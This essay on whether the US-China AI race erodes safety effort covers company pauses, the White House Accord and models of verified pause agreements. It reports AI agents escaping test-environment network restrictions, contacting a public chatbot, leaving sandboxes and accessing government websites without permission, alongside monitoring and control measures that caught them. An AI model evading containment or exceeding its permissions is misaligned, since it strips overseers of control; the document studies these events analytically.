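Abiri replies that no lead in AI lasts long enough to justify the risk, because the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But a gap in test scores doesn't measure how much time American developers would lose to a rule. Goujon and colleagues estimate that Chinese models have trailed by three to 14 months since 2023, so a rule that delayed American models by one month would use up between 7% and a third of the lead. That is a real loss, but the United States could bear it, especially if the rule prevented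 a serious accident. Abiri adds that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty about what the law allows.

The argument has not always persuaded lawmakers. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to block state AI laws for ten years, but the measure never became law. California passed a narrower law that year requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

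Talk in Washington of an AI race can also weaken people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 plan to win a race for "global dominance" in AI. One Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails.

### Chinese rules

China's government has its own version of the argument, although Abiri cautions that the evidence is more circumstantial because officials debate policy in private. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must master high-end chips and basic software, and also warned of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges". Two years earlier, regulators had softened their generative AI rules before issuing them, dropping an unrealistic standard for accuracy and a general requirement for companies to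 get a license before launching a service. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

Even the softened rules require companies to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". American federal law has no similar requirements. But the Chinese rules mostly govern what a model tells the public, and would do much less to stop one from breaking out of a test environment. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments to set up safety teams and test their models for risks. These commitments don't show how much money or compute the companies spend on safety.

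### Testing, staff and broken promises

American companies don't regularly publish figures on safety effort either, so most of the evidence comes from employees and from changes in company policy. In April 2025, people who tested OpenAI's models told the Financial Times that they now had days, in some cases less than a week, for work they once had months to do. OpenAI answered that it had automated part of the testing. Automation can make a short test as good as a long one, but some problems appear only after people have used a model for a while.

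In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. One of the team's leaders, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, saying the team had struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team.

More people left in 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". People who quit in protest may be unusually worried, and they no longer see what the company does next. Their departures can also push a company toward caution. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) lists resignations and warnings from former researchers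 among the reasons OpenAI began to consider slowing down.

Some AI companies have weakened their written safety commitments. When OpenAI revised its safety policy in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to ensure that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more powerful models unless it could be sure in advance that its safeguards were adequate. One reason it gave was that stopping alone would achieve little if competitors carried on.

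### OpenAI pauses twice

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows for adjustments, but it also made the company slow down. It requires adequate safeguards for a model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability, even during development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached this level in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its safety tests and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security standards.

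OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. The company said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It had not previously monitored all training runs in which models used tools, but now required this for its more capable models. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored, so monitoring $10 billion of work would add about $2 billion.

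On September 20 an OpenAI agent got around the network restrictions in a test environment and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, and decided to abandon the training run involved and start a new one. Its agents had also exceeded their instructions in other cases, such as by accessing government websites without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that on September 28 the company delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" in testing.

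The controls have continued to grow. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that the company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run.

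These are the clearest cases of a leading company giving up speed for safety, and OpenAI did so while competitors kept working. Still, it gave up fairly little. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total and covered only part of its work, and it had released Astra by September 11, five weeks after announcing that it would slow down. OpenAI also acted after its own systems had misbehaved, so nobody knows whether it would have paused for a danger that had not yet caused an embarrassing incident.

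Its main competitor, Anthropic, responded less dramatically, saying in August that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In July and August Anthropic also disclosed three cases in which its models had left their test environments, which it found by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. 北京商报 reports, without giving a source, that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams and paused nonessential training.

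### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and create board committees to review the auditor's findings. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that all of these commitments are voluntary.

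*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and that some companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what it covers. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Still, the Accord now has public deadlines, and a company that misses one will at least have to explain itself. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies are supposed to hire their auditors by December 31, and there are January dates for control standards and board reviews.

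Trump did not treat America's lead as a chance to be more careful. On the day of the signing, he said there would be no "second place" in the contest with China. The two countries had agreed a week earlier to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but he had little interest in doing more, saying, "I didn’t want to do anything, because we’re leading". In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead makes the leader safer, but only if the leader chooses to use it that way.

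State and European laws are harder to ignore than a voluntary accord. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law and the EU's AI Act. The framework covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally. The laws seem to have produced at least some formal safety work despite the warnings about China.

### Rivals, countries and money

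Rivalry between companies is most clearly linked to weaker safety effort. The people who complained about short tests and scarce compute were talking about product launches, and both OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned competitors when they loosened their policies. OpenAI has said its own pause hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Altman told employees in September that he might try to arrange a pause with rival companies. This kind of rivalry could reduce safety even if China were not involved.

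Rivalry between countries has mainly affected the rules, and has affected what happens inside laboratories less directly. It helped Trump justify canceling his predecessor's safeguards, and Chinese regulators may have softened their own rules partly because of it. It can also be hard to separate from rivalry between companies. When DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Altman treated it as a new competitor and said OpenAI would bring forward some of its own releases. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, used the model in an argument about China, calling it proof that Trump had been right to cancel the earlier order.

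There is little evidence that a shortage of money has reduced safety effort. OpenAI paused training and added expensive monitoring in a year when it expected a heavy loss. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company told reporters that it would not pass the monitoring costs directly to customers, so it is covering them from its own funds. But investors were still willing to cover such losses, so we can't tell from the pauses what the company would do if investors stopped.

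A shortage of compute is easier to see. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because people were using Astra so heavily. A company in that position has to divide its chips between customers, research and monitoring. Leike's complaint about compute suggests that safety teams can be left short even when a company is raising plenty of money. But a training pause can free some chips for customers, so the company gives up less by pausing than it seems to.

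Very little of this evidence is about attrition. Trump and Cruz talk about leading and winning a race, and neither has proposed cutting safety so that America can afford to build for longer than China. The leaking tanks at Hanford may be the closest example, but even there it is hard to tell how much was due to saving money and how much to rushing.

A better test would be whether AI companies cut monitoring and safety staff when investors become less willing to fund them. Alphabet's shares fell sharply in October 2026, but it is too early to know whether that affected its safety work. The new auditors could collect the figures needed to find out. But under the Accord, their reports go to committees of the companies' own boards, and the public may never see them.

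## Whether costly races lead to agreements on AI

Two sides in a costly contest could both gain by stopping early and sharing the savings. In the basic war of attrition, two equal sides can expect to spend as much between them as the prize is worth. If they split the prize on the first day, they would save all that money. The saving grows with the cost of the contest, so an expensive race over compute ought to push the United States and China toward an agreement. The wish to save money helped produce the Washington naval treaty of 1922. But arms control is rare, and in 2026 the people who want limits on AI mostly cite its dangers rather than the cost of the race.

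### Why rivals keep paying

A deal has to give each side at least what it expects to get by continuing to compete. Suppose the prize is worth $1,000 billion and each side would have to spend another $100 billion to settle the contest. One side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, so it expects $700 billion after costs and wants at least that much from a deal. Its rival thinks the odds are even and wants at least $400 billion. Together they want $1,100 billion, so no split satisfies both. If settling the contest cost each side $200 billion, they would want only $900 billion between them and could make a deal. Higher costs therefore make a deal possible only when they are large enough to offset the two sides' disagreement about their chances of winning.

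Governments are likely to disagree about who is winning in AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude it was ahead.

A side that knows it is behind may want a deal to gain time to catch up, and if the side that is ahead suspects this, it will refuse to pause. Before the Reykjavik summit, Soviet officials hoped that limits on missile defense would give their own researchers time to catch up.

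Because data centers earn money, closing them also saves less than scrapping battleships did. If American companies spent $700 billion a year on compute and earned back $500 billion, shutting everything down would save only $200 billion. Stopping only the training of new models would keep most of the income but also much of the spending.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to agreements is that verification, or checking that the other side is complying, can itself be dangerous. A country that lets inspectors count its missiles may also show them where the missiles are. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side would leave the other too exposed, so both keep arming even though they would like to save the money.

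Inspectors at a data center could learn how a developer trains its models, or how to sabotage the building. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, hopes that monitoring equipment will be able to show whether chips are training a model or just running one, without revealing much else. If governments don't trust the equipment, they could let the rival's inspectors see all the work the chips are doing, which would give away secrets. They could also switch the chips off and let the inspectors confirm it, but they would lose the income from the chips.

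### A pause with a clock

An agreement also has to last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop making AI more capable but continue safety research. The danger is a breakout, in which one of them secretly resumes development.

If the follower broke out on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level, twice its lag. In the model, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from picking up the leader's methods. As it closes the gap, it has less to learn from the leader and has to rely on its own slower research. The leader therefore has 12 months to discover the breakout and resume development.

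But chips keep arriving during the pause. As in Gan's model of racing laboratories, compute doubles every six months, so a secret program that starts later has more compute. After one year of the pause, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years it could catch up in 5.7 months. The leader then has less than half as long to respond, even though the gap between their models hasn't changed.

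To test whether the two governments would accept such a pause, Gan gives each outcome a value. Each government gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A government that breaks the pause gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time. If the rival does, both return to racing and get 1.0 each. A government with a probability p of being discovered in time therefore expects 3.2 − 2.2p from breaking the pause, which is no better than the 2.5 from pausing once p reaches 32%.

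Inspectors need a 32% chance of finding a secret program in time. If they have 12 months, they would still have that chance with searches that take 31 months on average. With less time, they have to search faster, which costs more. Neither government will pay more than 1.5 for inspections, because that is what it gains from pausing instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Months left to answer a breakout | Monitoring cost for each side | Worth paying? |
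|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The cost of inspections passes 1.5 after 18.9 months. From then on, inspections could still deter cheating, but they would cost more than the agreement is worth to either government.

Gan finds several ways to change that date. If the follower also promises to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check this too, pausing becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring lets the agreement last 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. A one-month delay between discovering a breakout and responding to it shortens the agreement to 14.8 months.

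Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the exposure of secrets that worries Coe and Vaynman. If that exposure made monitoring 75% more costly, the two governments would not sign. The 32% standard is also low. It makes cheating not worth the risk, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times out of three. Governments that wanted better protection would have to pay for more monitoring, and the agreement would end sooner.

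### Saving money and avoiding disaster

In Gan's example, each side has two motives for agreeing to pause. Of the 1.5 that each gains by pausing, 0.9 comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower development costs.

In this example, neither saving money nor reducing danger is enough alone to support an agreement. With both motives, the governments need at least 6.9 months to answer a breakout, and they have 12. They would need 54 months if AI carried no danger and a pause only saved money, and 27 if a pause only reduced danger. Money alone could support an agreement at the start if the savings were about twice as large, so a more expensive race makes agreement easier. All these figures depend on the values Gan chose, and Gan says no evidence shows how much governments value survival or control over AI.

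The danger can also be too great for an agreement to work. The example assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe if both sides race, but in Gan's separate simulation of a race the risk is 80%. At 80%, a government that caught its rival cheating would rather stay behind than restart the race, and the rival, knowing this, would have little fear of getting caught. An agreement then becomes possible only after about six months of safety research, which makes the threat to restart believable, and it lasts only until month 10.4. But if the risk were 28%, the governments would gain so little from pausing that the agreement would end almost immediately.

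In Gan's simulation, a one-year pause that holds lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a two-year pause lowers it to 7%. Gan assumes that the first country to reach the most advanced level in the model can then end the danger from the other's AI. If the follower instead carries on to the same level, a two-year pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 79%.

### How overbuilding shortens a pause

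If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement in Gan's model would last 10.9 months instead of 18.9. A country that wants the option of pausing later therefore has a reason to care how fast both sides are adding chips now. Gan takes the growth of compute as given, but the model implies that if both sides stopped adding chips when the pause began, the leader would have about as long to respond after two years as on the first day. Both sides would also save much more money than by stopping only training. However, chip makers and the owners of half-built data centers would object, and inspectors would have to monitor chip factories as well.

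American overbuilding could also make Beijing less willing to trust an American promise to pause. In the main version of the model, the follower has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader, however many chips the leader has. Gan tries another version in which this time shrinks as the leader's compute grows. After one year, the follower has only seven months to respond, and the agreement ends after 12.4 months.

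A wide gap has the opposite effect, because the follower needs longer to close it. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at Gan's basic monitoring cost. Export controls are meant to slow the follower's own research, and slowing it by a quarter would extend the leader's 12 months to 13.5. Better security against theft and distillation could reduce the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, and halving that rate would extend the 12 months to almost 15.

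So American spending makes a later pause easier to hold if it widens the gap, and harder if China responds by also building more. But a wide gap also makes the follower more tempted to cheat, because it gains less from an agreement that preserves its smaller share. If the leader could expect 60% of the control over AI after a race, rather than half, Gan's agreement would last only 2.9 months.

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at the practical problem of finding the chips. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, which makes it easier to track. Training one of the most advanced models may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. If inspectors could account for 99% of the world's chips, they would miss 10,000 out of one million, or 100,000 out of ten million. The larger number would be enough for a very large secret training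 run.

Hidden chips also become more useful with time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of AI by a factor of three to 60 each year. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips before it starts, so talk of future limits could speed up the buildup. Once chips have spread to many owners and countries, Barnett thinks it may be practically impossible to collect them. A financial crash could also spread chips widely if bankrupt companies sold theirs to any willing buyer.

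### Plan A and its critics

The AI Futures Project has proposed a long joint pause, which it calls Plan A. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They would pause in 2035, when AI had reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centers. Developers would train models only in audited data centers, and their research would be open to scrutiny.

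The main purpose of a pause is to avoid a dangerous race, and any savings are a bonus. A five-year pause would have to last more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's basic example could. That would require much cheaper monitoring, a slower build-up of chips or a larger gain from cooperating. Opening up research might help inspectors, but it could also teach the follower methods that would help it break out of the agreement.

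Rendall and colleagues also base their argument mainly on the dangers of racing. They think an American attempt to reach superintelligence first could end with China winning, a war, or both countries losing control of their AI. They say China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", so an American sprint could provoke the race that Washington fears. They want the United States to work on safety both on its own and with other countries.

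Gan's simulation gives some support for pausing alone. If the leader pauses for 12 months and the follower doesn't, the risk of catastrophe is 29%, almost as low as when both pause for that long. But the pause uses up the leader's whole lead, so it can't safely pause for longer unless the follower pauses too.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject any agreement on AI in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They give two reasons why China would want one. First, they expect China to cheat while American courts make American companies comply, and they cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. Second, they note that China is behind in both models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down. They advise keeping advanced technology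 away from China and going as fast as possible.

Their suspicion doesn't by itself rule out an agreement like Gan's, which already assumes that either side will cheat if cheating pays. Their doubts about verification are more serious. They say inspectors can't control AI by counting it, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a fraudulent email. This is a good argument against trying to police how people use AI. It is weaker against Plan A, because those inspectors would look for large training runs, which need many chips.

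Dodge and Hochberg also doubt that inspectors could monitor computing time. But their own policy requires Washington to know where the chips are, and they describe how poorly it tracks them now. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Smuggling would undermine Dodge and Hochberg's policy as well as a treaty. They could fairly answer that Washington can police American sellers without China's permission, whereas inspectors would need it.

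Others would build a lead first and negotiate from it. In May 2026, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could have good talks with China about AI "because we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that Bessent also said Beijing was interested in guardrails because America was ahead. Anthropic has similarly argued that a larger lead would give America more influence over AI safety in China.

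A rival that expects to fall further behind has more reason to accept limits, but the leader must also be willing to give something up. In September Trump gave America's lead as a reason not to do more. A leader can always wait until its lead is a little bigger, and both sides add more chips in the meantime.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. In Beijing in May, their governments discussed a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups. Before the September meeting in Washington, NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reported that experts saw little chance of the two leaders changing the pattern of competition and mistrust. Informal talks between American and Chinese specialists were already under way.

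The September meeting produced somewhat more than the experts had expected. Besides the channel for AI incidents, the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. Bessent expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

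Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying they agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips unresolved. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

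American officials justify these agreements as protection against accidents, misuse and misunderstandings, not as a way to save money. None of the agreements limits how much compute either country can build.

The two governments have started with steps that need little or no inspection. Each can report an accident or share a testing method without opening its data centers. They can't easily check that a human approves the other's military decisions, but each has its own reasons to want control over its weapons, as with the locks on nuclear bombs. A limit on training would be much harder, because each government would gain by breaking it secretly.

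### The limits OpenAI proposed

American AI companies have gone further in public than the two governments. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

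Companies that support limits on AI do so because of the danger, although companies that spend this much could also benefit if their competitors slowed down. The limits might not save them much money, because a company that stopped at a limit could still buy chips to serve more customers and would have to pay for the safeguards.

An agreement like this needs a measure that everyone accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Laboratories can calculate it with little compute, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how clever a model is.

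In his December 4 reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's scores and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting text. The naval powers had a similar problem after 1922, when they limited battleships and then competed to build cruisers.

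Kaplan's objection is to the measure, and Anthropic's offer to collaborate suggests that the two companies could agree on a better one. They would still need other laboratories, including Chinese ones, to join, and a way to check the scores each company reports.
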